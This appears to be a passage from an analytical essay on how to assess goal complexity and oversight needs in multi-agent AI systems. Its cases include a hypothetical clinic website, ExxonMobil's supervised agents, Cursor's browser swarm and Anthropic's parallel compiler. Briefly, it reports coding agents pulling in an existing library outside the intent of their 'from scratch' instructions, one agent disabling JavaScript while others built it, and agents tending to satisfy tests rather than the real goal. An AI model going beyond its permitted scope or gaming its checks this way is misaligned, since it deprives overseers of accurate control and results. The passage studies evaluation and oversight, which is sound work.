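Brief 14 is a GC.1 task because it has one aim and a direct route. Brief 34 might count as GC.2 because booking an appointment takes a longer sequence of actions. The orchestrator has to divide the objective into many subgoals, put them in order and weigh thoroughness against cost, which fits GC.4. The system includes the orchestrator, so it also scores GC.4. It interprets an underspecified objective, which is a feature of GC.5, but it doesn't generate its own goals without limit.

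These levels are ranks, so adding them makes no sense and averaging them isn't much better. With forty workers at GC.1 and the orchestrator at GC.4, the average is 1.07, roughly the level of a program that summarises documents. The highest level among the workers is GC.2, or GC.4 if the orchestrator is counted. The levels also describe the agents' jobs, not what the agents could do.

A low grade matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link an agent's grade to how people should check it. For a GC.1 agent, they consider it enough to compare its output with what somebody asked for, for example by checking a program's summaries against human-written ones. Agents with complex goals may make long-term plans and trade-offs that people can't easily judge directly, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest methods such as building a hierarchy of evaluations or examining the model's internal reasoning.

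An assessor who grades every clinic worker GC.1 would choose the simple check each time. Brief 14, for example, passes if its nine fields have the right labels. All forty briefs could pass this way, and a patient with some sight might still be unable to read the text.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a view from systems theory, that complex goals often have properties that nobody could predict by analysing the subgoals separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar claim about behaviour, that a system does things no single agent's design fully predicts because the agents influence one another's decisions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that narrow benchmarks can't capture all the abilities and failures that matter when agents work together. These are general arguments without measurements, and a system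 can behave unpredictably while pursuing a very simple goal. They support testing whole systems but don't show that a system's goal is more complex than its agents' goals.

### Description length

Kolmogorov complexity allows a more exact version of the claim, because mathematicians have proved theorems about how the description length of a whole relates to the description lengths of its parts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) credits the idea to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who introduced it independently between 1964 and 1966. Unlike Shannon entropy, which needs a set of possible messages with probabilities, Kolmogorov complexity applies to a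 single text, such as one brief.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) compares Kolmogorov complexity to the size of a file after compression. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can include an interpreter for another language. *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity* (Bauwens and Shen, 2011) describes the conditional version, K(x | y), as the length of the shortest program that transforms y into x. This is small if y already contains most of x.

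Let b₁ to b₄₀ be the clinic's briefs, and let s be the coordination information, meaning the order of the tasks, the way to combine their results and what the finished site has to achieve. The resolved goal G consists of the briefs together with s. Any program that prints all of G needs only a short addition to make it print one brief, so up to a fixed number of bits,

K(G) ≥ K(bᵢ) for every brief.

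On this measure, the largest brief can therefore never score noticeably higher than the whole. One can also describe G by listing the description of each brief and then adding whatever coordination information the briefs don't already reveal:

K(G) ≤ K(b₁) + … + K(b₄₀) + K(s | b₁, …, b₄₀) + a small correction.

This property is called subadditivity because describing things together takes no more bits than describing them separately, apart from the correction. The correction is needed because a program that unpacks several descriptions has to know where each one ends. Shen proves that for a pair of texts, x and y, the correction is at most 2 log₂ K(x) bits plus a constant. The logarithmic term is about 20 bits if x has a complexity of 1,000. Bauwens and Shen note that a logarithmic term of this kind can't be removed from the rule for splitting the complexity of a pair into its parts, though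 an exact version (up to a constant) exists for programs that mark their own ends. *Algorithmic Statistics* adds that the conditional term in that version must use the shortest program for the first text instead of the text itself.

The term K(s | b₁, …, b₄₀) is the information that the members' briefs omit, which an assessor would lack even after reading and understanding every brief. The formula uses "≤" instead of "=" because briefs repeat one another. For example, most of the clinic's briefs would include the address of the test site, the name of a screen reader and the format for the report.

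Suppose each of the forty briefs, with its context, has a complexity of 1,000 bits, of which 400 are the same in every brief. Their separate complexities add up to 40,000 bits. Describing them together takes 400 + 40 × 600 = 24,400 bits, because the shared 400 bits are counted only once. If the coordination information adds 3,000 bits, the resolved goal comes to 27,400 bits, ignoring the correction. The largest brief is about 1/27 of that total, so reporting it alone would understate the goal. The sum of the briefs overstates it by about 46%.

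The sum of the briefs is too low only if the coordination information is larger than the repetition between the briefs. Here the repetition is 39 × 400 = 15,600 bits, so the orchestrator's plan would have to be far more intricate for that to happen. On this measure, the strong form of the understatement claim can fail even in a system with a real plan and dependencies and a test of the combined result.

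Description length doesn't measure difficulty, however. "Fix the faults after finding them" takes very few bits but could involve ten hours of sorting out clashes. A brief listing 500 randomly chosen addresses to copy out would be long on this measure, although the work is dull and easy. Shen's survey includes the general result that more than 99% of all strings of a given length have a complexity close to that length, so most random material counts as nearly as complex as it is long. Description length can show that the briefs omit something, but not how much work the omitted part involves.

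There is also no general method for calculating K. Suppose a program could compute K for any text. A short program could then use it to search for the first text with a complexity above a billion bits and print that text. The short program would itself be a description of the text, far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Ordinary compression software gives only upper limits on K. An assessor could compress the forty briefs separately and then in one file to roughly estimate the repetition between them, but this would miss repetition when two briefs make the same point in different words. For texts as short as a brief, the fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language could also be larger than the whole score.

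### Why the wording gives the opposite answer

The manager's request, "Make our clinic's booking website usable by blind patients", is nine words long. Briefs 3, 14 and 34 contain 46, 28 and 44 words. If an assessor applied description length to the instructions as worded, each of these workers would have a more complex goal than the whole system, and scoring the agents one by one would overstate the system's goal instead of understating it.

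As with the bookshelf request, the manager's sentence is short partly because of what it leaves out. A vaguer request, such as "fix our website", would score even lower, although the system would have to decide more. An assessor who scored the system as one unit but read only the manager's sentence would give the lowest score of all, so system-level scoring alone doesn't avoid the problem.

The briefs contain much information that isn't in the request. Shen's survey includes a theorem that applying a fixed program to a text can raise its complexity by no more than a constant, which reflects the program's size. The extra information in the clinic's briefs therefore came from the website's code, the random element in the model's output, or the orchestrator itself, including everything its model learned in training. Because the model takes up billions of bits, the theorem sets no useful limit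 on how much the orchestrator can add. But it does show that an assessor who reads only the request ignores most of the places where the goal took shape.

An assessor should therefore score the resolved goal, which requires examining the tree, the briefs, the workers' choices and the decision to accept the result. That takes more work than reading one sentence or sampling a few briefs, and some of the choices may have left no usable record. A very detailed user request would need much less of this work, since it would already contain most of the resolved goal.

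### When no worker has anything to decide

Underspecification needs a separate score from goal complexity because splitting an objective affects the two differently. Dividing 20 hours of labour among workers leaves the total unchanged. But when the orchestrator answers a question the objective left open and writes the answer into a brief, that question is no longer in any worker's instructions, so it adds nothing to any worker's score.

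In the earlier count, the workers made only four of the twelve open choices. If four different workers made one each, those four would score 2 bits each and the other thirty-six would score zero, for an average of 0.2 bits per worker. Even the sum of all forty scores would be 8 bits, a third of the system's 24.

The gap could be wider. If the orchestrator's briefs had also specified the remaining details, such as how to word the image descriptions and how the calendar should read out a date, all forty workers would score zero, but the request would still have left 24 bits open. More complete briefs make the workers look less agentic by Chan and colleagues' criterion, even though the system accomplishes just as much from the same nine words.

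Most of the clinic's workers would score close to "Turn off the hall light" on both complexity and underspecification, because their goals are simple and leave little open. The manager's request is much closer to "Make money". An assessor who read only the briefs would have no reason to think that any agent in the system had faced an open question.

A rough remedy is to compare the briefs with the request and ask where each added detail came from. In the notation above, the amount added is K(b₁, …, b₄₀ | r), the length of the shortest program that turns the request r into the briefs. This includes plain facts as well as decisions. For example, the registration form's nine fields come from the website's code, so nobody had to choose them. Giving the program the code as well as the request would remove such facts and leave something closer to the decisions. Nobody can compute this quantity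 exactly, but a person can do an informal version by marking every detail in the briefs that neither the manager nor the website supplied, such as the fifteen minutes in brief 34.

### A real system whose parts and whole have separate ratings

The clinic's numbers only illustrate the argument. The most direct evidence comes from *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil. It gives every AI system two ratings. The capability level, C1 to C5, is what the system can technically do. The allowed autonomy level, A1 to A5, is how much the company permits it to do, and its number can't be higher than the capability level's.

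| Level | What the system can do | Comparable role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Perceives or does simple reasoning, and returns a result when called | Model or tool | Pattern recognition |
| C2 | Reasons well enough to help people make decisions | Adviser or assistant | Forecasting |
| C3 | Reasons, plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define | Junior operator | AI data analysis |
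| C4 | Plans in several steps and coordinates tools to carry out an open-ended workflow from a goal | Senior operator | Advanced coding agents |
| C5 | Also monitors itself and adapts, and can run entire operations | Plant manager | A self-running supply chain |

These levels rate general capability, but the step from C3 to C4 also involves goal complexity and underspecification. A C3 system can handle "analyze this dataset", while a C4 system can handle "build a market analysis report", which requires finding suitable data, analysing it, drawing charts, and writing and revising the text. The second request is more complex and less specified, so a C rating doesn't separate the two properties.

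One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent receives requests in ordinary language and passes them to sub-agents that specialise in data quality, job logs, gaps in live data, or gaps in one database. Each sub-agent usually reasons for only three or four steps, because the developers don't trust current models to reason for longer.

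When a user asks the system to "find and fix data gaps", the supervisor calls one sub-agent to detect the gaps, then the log specialist to find out why the data went missing, and then another sub-agent to start a repair job. None of these sub-agents works on both finding and fixing the gaps.

Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3, because it can look up records, compare the data with a reliable reference and use tools on its own. They rate the whole system C4, because it breaks a goal into subtasks, coordinates several specialists and combines their results. The system falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself or adapt. They conclude that an assessor should rate a multi-agent system as a whole instead of its components in isolation.

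The understatement claim predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The difference is one level on a five-level scale. The company rated its own system, and Zheng and colleagues don't report whether independent raters would agree. They also don't rate the supervisor separately, although the system earns its C4 mostly through the supervisor's abilities. Their second system, which also has a supervisor and specialists, gets only C3 as a whole, so having several agents doesn't automatically raise the rating.

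Their conclusion is also partly built into their definitions. They define agentic AI as an application whose components together produce autonomous behaviour that nobody can attribute to any single component. Anyone who accepts that definition will want to rate the composed system before looking at any cases. The data-repair system illustrates the principle more than it tests it.

No other published study appears to rate a multi-agent system and its individual agents on the same scale. Wang and colleagues come closest. Their step count applies to tasks of any size, but they used it for tasks within agents' runs, not for the individual agents in a system.

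The higher rating didn't change how much ExxonMobil let the system do. A C3 system can have at most A3 and a C4 system can have A4, but the company chose A3, where a person approves consequential actions. It did so because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it. In this framework, underrating a system lowers the maximum freedom it can be given, which sounds like a safe mistake.

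Understating the goal could still be harmful. Zheng and colleagues list safeguards that keep the system from acting beyond A3, including a limit on loop repetitions and an audit record that nobody can alter. Those safeguards make sense for a system that can find a gap, diagnose it and launch a repair without help. A company that looked only at the sub-agents, each with its three or four steps of reasoning, might see no reason to build them.

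## When does the claim fail?

Scoring agents one by one does not always understate the goal's complexity, so an assessor cannot reliably correct the error by rounding up. In the clinic example, adding the forty briefs together overstated the goal's description length by about 46%. In other cases, this method gives the right score, or one that is too high for reasons unrelated to repeated text.

### Counting the orchestrator

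The orchestrator is an agent too. If an assessor includes the clinic's orchestrator and takes the highest score among the agents on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the result is GC.4, which is correct for the whole system.

This objection narrows the claim to assessors who look only at workers or who average the scores. The assessor still has to score the orchestrator by the objective it received and the plan it wrote, because the orchestrator's own labour is only 10 of the job's 30 hours. If the assessor credits the orchestrator with all 30 hours, adding the workers' 20 would count them twice and bring the total to 50. The plan also doesn't contain every decision, because the orchestrator settled only 16 of the 24 bits that the request left open, and the other 8 appear only in what the workers produced.

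The objection also assumes that one agent does the splitting. Sometimes the plan is a program that a person wrote, and the agents only fill in its steps. A list of the system's agents wouldn't include the program, so an assessor could score every agent and never see the plan.

In other systems, several layers of agents split the objective. Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how the coding software company Cursor built a web browser this way. A root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions and writes no code. When part of the job is big enough to divide again, it starts a subplanner, which takes over that part completely and can start subplanners of its own. Workers pick up the resulting tasks without information about the larger system or contact with other workers, and each reports only to the planner that requested the task.

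An assessor who scores the root planner therefore sees the objective and the first split, but the rest of the plan is spread among the subplanners. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, includes a screenshot of one machine working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The screenshot lists nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. Each planner has a plan, and an assessor who picked the one for parsing style sheets could easily mistake its plan for the whole. Even the root planner on that machine wasn't at the top. Lin told Willison that the team had divided the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine, so people made the first split.

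Workers can also divide the work among themselves, without an orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler this way. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file, with a name like "parse_if_statement", in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose again. Carlini says the agents mostly picked the "next most obvious" problem.

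In this system, the objective is easy to find, but the assessor has no plan to score. The agents' prompt describes the project and instructs them to break it into small pieces. If the assessor relies on that prompt, each agent's goal is as complex as the system's, and adding up all sixteen would count the compiler sixteen times, whereas the name of the file an agent has just claimed suggests a goal that is only part of a compiler. Only the project's history records how the agents actually divided the work, because it shows which claims they made and released.

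### Systems without a compound goal

If a system doesn't need a plan, scoring its parts can't miss one. Zheng and colleagues rated ExxonMobil's data-repair system C4 although its sub-agents were C3. They also describe a second ExxonMobil system, a copilot for engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 job logs, inspection records and other field reports a year. When an engineer asks a question, a supervisor agent sends it to a specialist agent. One specialist queries databases, another searches operating procedures, and others read engineering drawings, look for signs of failure, monitor sensor data or calculate what size of equipment a well needs.

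Both systems have a supervisor above a set of specialists, and the copilot has more kinds of specialist, six against four. Yet Zheng and colleagues rate the copilot C3 as a whole, "with emerging characteristics of C4". The data-repair supervisor links detection, diagnosis and repair into one compound goal, and each stage depends on the one before. The copilot's supervisor follows an established workflow and matches each question to a specialist, whose answer normally completes the job. In the earlier notation, the copilot has almost no coordination information s, so the specialist's brief contains nearly all of the resolved goal.

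Zheng and colleagues don't rate the copilot's specialists individually, so the match between the specialists and the whole copilot is an inference. It's reasonable because a single specialist has the abilities they cite as typical of C3, such as writing and running a database query.

The match also depends on ignoring the range of goals a system can achieve, which Shavit and colleagues count as part of its goal complexity. The copilot handles six kinds of question, while each specialist handles one. By that definition, scoring the specialists separately would understate the system's goal complexity, even though no single question is harder for the system than for the specialist that handles it.

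An engineer can have a compound goal that the copilot lacks. For example, an engineer deciding whether to replace a pump might ask for its failure history, then the sensor readings, then the right size for a new one. The engineer splits the goal into questions and combines the answers, and the company permits the copilot only to advise. If the developers let the supervisor chain those three questions itself, the system would probably move up to C4 without requiring any change to the specialists.

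### A million moves with nothing left to decide

The clinic's request was both complex and vague, but a system can have a demanding goal without having to settle many open questions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

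In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one wrong move ruins the solution. Earlier experiments found that leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each agent received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. The agent returned its move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next agent.

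The system corrects errors by voting. For each move, it collects answers from independent calls until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers are all the same (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the system gets all s moves right with that probability raised to the power s. If each answer is wrong one time in a thousand, roughly the rate they measured for short responses, a system without voting has practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. They used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

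The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. To reduce these clusters of errors, the system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked the model again, because both were signs that its reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

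Voting depends on each task having one right answer. Agents that solve a Hanoi move correctly all return the same answer, but two good descriptions of the clinic's front door will almost certainly use different words, so neither would get three votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues list inexact matches among the problems to solve before the method can handle open-ended work. In a preliminary version, agents also proposed ways to split a problem in two and voted on the proposals. This version solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. Those agents had to choose a method, but each problem still had one right answer.

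Before the main experiment began, its designers specified the procedure, the size of each step, the information passed between agents, the answer format and the winning margin. They did this to test models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to think of one.

How much the individual agents' scores understate this system's complexity depends on the measure. If the measure is the number of steps, each agent scores 1 and the system scores 1,048,575, so the highest agent score is too low by a factor of about a million, while the sum of the agents' scores is exactly right. If the measure is the number of choices left open, the agents and the system all score zero, so the agents' scores don't understate the system's. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, each agent is at GC.1 and the system is at most one level higher, because it has a single goal and a fixed way of reaching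 it.

The whole goal has a short description, since a program of a few lines could print all the moves, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, the complete procedure and a statement that the goal is to move the entire stack, so a single prompt is about as long as a description of the whole goal. Adding up the lengths of a million prompts would therefore overstate the goal's description length by a factor of about a million.

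Meyerson and colleagues see the narrow steps as a safety advantage because developers can restrict and audit an agent that does only one small thing. However, the procedure determines the next move without mentioning the goal. If the designers deleted the sentence about moving the entire stack, the agents could probably do just as well, and an auditor who read one prompt would learn only that the task involved moving disks.

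### The compiler and the browser

The two large coding projects are closer to ordinary work than a puzzle is. Carlini asked for a C compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC (the widely used free compiler), could compile Linux, and supported several types of processor. He gave almost no detail about how to build it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

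Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the code and, as Willison quotes him, called it "a competent textbook implementation". But the compiler has to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. Its own assembler and linker (the tools that turn its output into a finished program) were still buggy, and by the end of the project new features often broke old ones.

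Carlini left the method open but specified success closely, and he spent most of his effort on tests. He warns that the test of success has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". The tests also split up some of the work. Hundreds of separate failing tests gave the agents hundreds of separate tasks, but compiling Linux was one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so different agents could find different bugs. For an assessor, Carlini and his test software are the closest thing to an orchestrator in this system.

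The browser was a larger project. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, although Yan gives the figure as 200,000 lines. About 2,000 agents ran at the peak. The browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, didn't work because one agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. Lin told Willison that Cursor never meant the browser to be a usable product.

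Yan says that these demonstrations have "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. This description fits the compiler well but the browser less well, even though the browser agents could consult published web standards and check their pages against reference images. Lin blames several of the browser's faults on what his instructions left out. When he told agents to implement the standards, they spent their time on features that few sites use. He had assumed that they would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after he added explicit instructions and time limits. The first version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser.

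Lin also told the agents to build the browser from scratch but didn't specify which existing libraries they could use. One agent was waiting for others to finish the JavaScript engine, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, as a temporary replacement so it could keep working. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem.

The three projects differ in how much their goals left open. The Hanoi system had a long goal that left nothing open. The compiler's goal left the method open but came with a fairly complete test of success, and the browser's left much of both the method and the test open. Scoring the workers one by one misses no decisions in the Hanoi system and the most in the browser.

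### Scoring what agents can do

The scores so far mostly come from the agents' briefs. An assessor could instead score agents by their abilities, as most tests of AI models do. If the worker with brief 14 runs on a model that could manage the whole clinic project, the worker scores GC.1 by its brief and GC.4 by its ability.

Scoring goal complexity by an agent's ability can give far too high a score. Suppose forty copies of a leading model rename 2,000 photographs, 50 each. Every agent scores GC.4 by ability, but the whole job is barely GC.1. In the clinic example, forty capable workers would also score GC.4, which matches the system's score. That match is no evidence that the assessor has identified the goal, because the workers would score the same if the orchestrator had asked them to turn off the lights.

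Cursor's later experiment with SQLite, a widely used database program, shows that a system's goal only loosely determines which model its workers need. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026), Cursor gave its agents the 835-page SQLite manual and told them to rebuild the program without its source code, its tests or internet access. In some runs, one model did both the planning and the coding, and in others an expensive model planned and a cheaper one, Composer 2.5, wrote the code. Workers running GPT-5.5 cost $9,373, while Composer workers under an Opus 4.8 planner cost $411. Cursor reports that every mix of models produced similar quality.

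Composer 2.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, so the runs that used it for workers don't show that weak workers are enough when the planner is strong. According to The Decoder, the gap in cost comes almost entirely from the price of each model. The choice of planner also affected cost. When Fable 5 planned for the same Composer workers, the workers used far more tokens, and the run cost $2,234 in total instead of $1,339. The workers' ability can't explain that difference because it was the same in both runs.

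The Hanoi system is a better example of agents with modest abilities and a demanding joint task, but there ability scores have the opposite error and underestimate what the system can do. Models working alone solved puzzles of five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, while the system completed more than a million moves.

Ability can also mean either the model's ability or that of the agent built from it. Zheng and colleagues' C levels seem to measure the ability of an agent as the company built it, with its tools and its limit of three or four reasoning steps. The same model with more tools and no step limit might rate higher than C3. To judge what a worker could do if it ignored its brief, an assessor needs to know the model's ability, or at least its ability with the tools and permissions it has. Neither kind of ability is much evidence of what the system is trying to achieve.

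### Goals that a system can't reach

A stated objective can overstate the complexity of the goal a system pursues. A simple chatbot told to cure cancer isn't pursuing a more complex goal than before in any useful sense. If the assessor scores the system by its stated objective, the agents' scores may look too low only because the system's score is too high.

Carlini has given successive Claude models the same compiler project as a benchmark. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The objective was equally complex each time, so its complexity doesn't indicate which system could achieve it.

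Coordination can make as much difference as the model. Cursor ran its old and new multi-agent systems on the same SQLite task. After four hours, the old one passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, depending on the models, while the new one passed between 73% and 85%. In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 code changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits. Separate planners sometimes built the same component twice without knowing it. The old system eventually reached 97% in one configuration, and The Decoder doesn't suggest that it was incapable of the task. But someone who knew only the stated objective and the models' abilities would not have predicted the gap.

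An even clearer case is an early version of Cursor's browser project, in which agents of equal status chose their own tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and Lin says no agent took responsibility for the hard problems. The objective was still a whole browser, but in practice the system was pursuing a series of minor edits. Low scores for its agents would have been accurate, but a system score based on the objective would have been too high.

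Carlini's agents also chose their own tasks and did much better. His system used a different model, a separate claim file for each task and a large set of ready-made tests. Nobody has compared the two designs in a way that shows which of these differences mattered.

A system can pursue a goal without reaching it, just as a beginner who enters a chess tournament is still trying to win. This matters for oversight, because a system that tries to repair a database and fails can do a lot of damage. Whether a system is pursuing a goal shows in what it does. Cursor's later planners divided the browser into parts and kept assigning the difficult ones, so it makes sense to say that the later system was trying to build a browser, even though the result had faults. An assessor can check for this by comparing the objective with the subgoals that agents attempt.

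The table shows the direction of the error under each condition. "Understates" means the agents' scores are lower than the score of the goal the system actually pursues.

| Condition | Scoring the agents one by one | Case |
|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator splits an open objective, and the assessor scores only the workers, by brief | Understates on the highest score; the sum also understates labour and open choices | The clinic |
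| The same system, but the assessor includes the orchestrator and scores the objective it received | Roughly matches on the highest score; overstates if the assessor adds the workers' labour | The clinic |
| The assessor adds up the description lengths of briefs that repeat one another | Overstates, unless the coordination information is larger than the repetition | The clinic |
| People or fixed software settle everything before the run | Matches on open choices; understates the number of steps on the highest score | Towers of Hanoi |
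| Several layers of planners do the splitting | Understates unless the assessor finds the top planner and any split that people made above it | Cursor's browser |
| Workers choose their own tasks from a shared objective | Matches if the assessor scores the shared prompt; understates if the assessor scores the claimed task | Anthropic's compiler |
| Each request goes to one specialist | Matches, except on the range of requests | ExxonMobil's oilfield copilot |
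| The assessor scores ability, and capable agents have trivial tasks | Overstates | Renaming photographs |
| The assessor scores ability, and the job is too long for any one agent | Understates | Towers of Hanoi |
| The system never attempts the hard parts of its objective | Roughly matches; the stated objective overstates | Cursor's early browser system |

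## Does any member, or the group itself, hold the overall goal?

Comparing an objective with the subgoals that agents attempt can show that a system is pursuing the objective, but it doesn't show which agent, if any, has the objective as its own goal. An assessor needs to know this to decide which agents to examine. Examining one agent closely could be enough if that agent holds the overall goal, but if none does, the assessor could examine the clinic's orchestrator and all forty workers separately without finding the goal.

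Holding a goal doesn't require a humanlike mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that their account of AI agency doesn't require humanlike mental states. Their example is a robot that does complex things in a room without having humanlike beliefs about it. For scoring, an agent or a group can be said to hold a goal if something in it represents the goal and it changes course when its current actions stop serving that goal.

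Writers on human groups and minds disagree about whether one person holds the goal of a joint project and uses the others to achieve it, the group itself holds it, or nobody does.

### One agent holds the goal

The clinic seems to fit the single-holder view well. The manager wants a website that blind patients can use, the orchestrator receives that objective, and the workers follow their briefs.

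*Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) describes a human case with the same structure. Abel wants his house painted. He offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he says, then tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Charlie quits halfway through, and Baker says he doesn't care because he will get his money anyway. Someone committed to getting the house painted would take over the painting, tell Abel or try to change Charlie's mind. Baker therefore intended only to do as Abel said. According to Shapiro, if Charlie comes back and finishes, the two men will still have painted the house together intentionally, although only Abel intended that they paint it.

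Shapiro, a legal philosopher, uses the painters example to argue against Michael Bratman's theory of shared agency. For Bratman, two people share an intention to cook dinner if each intends that they cook it, each intends that both their intentions help bring this about, their detailed plans fit together, and both know all this. If one cook secretly swaps the other's water for wine, they have made dinner, but not in the way they both planned. The theory works for two people cooking together but not for a company like Microsoft, where many employees have never heard of each other and some don't care whether the product succeeds.

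The clinic's workers are closer to Baker than to the cooks, since the worker with brief 14 doesn't know that brief 13 exists. Their briefs have to be so precise because, as Shapiro explains, people who aren't committed to a project's success usually need detailed guidance. They also usually need somebody who can settle conflicts and monitor their work.

In Shapiro's theory, a group shares a plan if somebody designed the plan for the members to follow and most of them accept it. Accepting it means doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs. The instruction "change nothing else" in brief 14 roughly achieves this. But members must also be able to find out the parts of the plan that concern them. If only the orchestrator has access to the task tree, the clinic's workers can't do this, so by Shapiro's definition they might not share a plan. They would be closer to tools that the orchestrator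 uses. Giving them access to the tree would remove this obstacle without changing any of the briefs.

The manager can intend a usable website while leaving almost everything about it open. This is a good reply to an obvious objection to the single-holder view, that the manager never had the complete goal because nobody at the clinic had thought about how the calendar should read out a date. In his earlier book on individual planning, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that people normally commit to partial plans and fill in the details later. Someone who decides in March to spend August in Lisbon has a real plan, even without a flight or a hotel, because it already gives that person a reason to look for flights and to turn down a job in Oslo that month.

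However, the traveller fills in their own plan, while the manager's plan passes to other agents. The pressure to fill a gap sensibly comes from wanting the end result, and Baker had no reason to work out how to finish the house once Charlie left. A worker with only its brief is in a similar position, so it will tend to fill a gap in whatever way completes the brief, even if the patient still can't book an appointment.

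Choosing a method doesn't change the traveller's goal, since any flight to Lisbon will do, but filling in unstated success criteria can, as when the orchestrator takes "blind" to mean "using a screen reader". Shapiro notes that where a shared plan leaves something out, participants may have to design their own subplans, which aren't shared unless the others accept them and which someone may contest later. The manager might contest the orchestrator's reading on the day the website opens, when a patient with poor sight complains about the small text. Until then, the manager holds a partial plan and the orchestrator holds a fuller one that the manager might reject. Some requirements will emerge only during the work, as they did for Simon's architect, so possibly nobody ever holds the fully specified goal.

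Shapiro also gives a case in which nobody intends the result. A parent asks two children to pick up their toys but makes clear that it's only a request. Each child complies to please the parent and hopes the other won't, so as to look better. The children clean the room together, but neither intended that they would. Shapiro argues that the parent didn't intend it either, because the request didn't settle whether they would clean the room and the parent could only hope they would. A defender of the single-holder view can reply that hoping for a clean room is close enough to intending it. An assessor could still learn the purpose of the tidying by asking the parent.

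### Nobody holds the goal

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a navigation team on a US Navy ship. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe its routine near land, where up to ten people worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two of them, one on each side of the ship, each used a sighting device to read the bearings (directions) of landmarks. They reported the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who logged them and repeated them aloud. Another member, the plotter, drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship was inside the small triangle where three lines crossed.

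Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins's remark that every transformation of the information used to compute a ship's position is "a trivial task for the person who performs it". Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) claims more generally that groups must have cognitive properties that depend on how the group is organised and can't be predicted from the properties of its members. On another ship, Hutchins met a chief boiler technician who, in 21 years of service, had never been on deck to see his ship enter or leave a port.

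The boiler technician presumably knew that ships go to ports, though, and the navigation team is an even weaker example of a group pursuing a goal that no member holds. Its navigator knew the whole process from long experience, although according to Keller and Bazerman nobody was aware of everything going on at any one moment. The team shows that no member needs to keep track of the whole process as it happens, which is a smaller claim than that no member needs to hold the goal.

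Blomberg quotes Hutchins and a colleague as saying that goals may be properties of institutions and "need not necessarily be properties of individuals". Blomberg also reports an observation by the human–computer interaction researchers Kaptelinin and Nardi that Hutchins's method suits highly structured systems to which one can attribute an overall goal. Without such a goal, it is difficult to interpret a system's activity as problem solving. An assessor who adopted the method would therefore still need another source for the goal.

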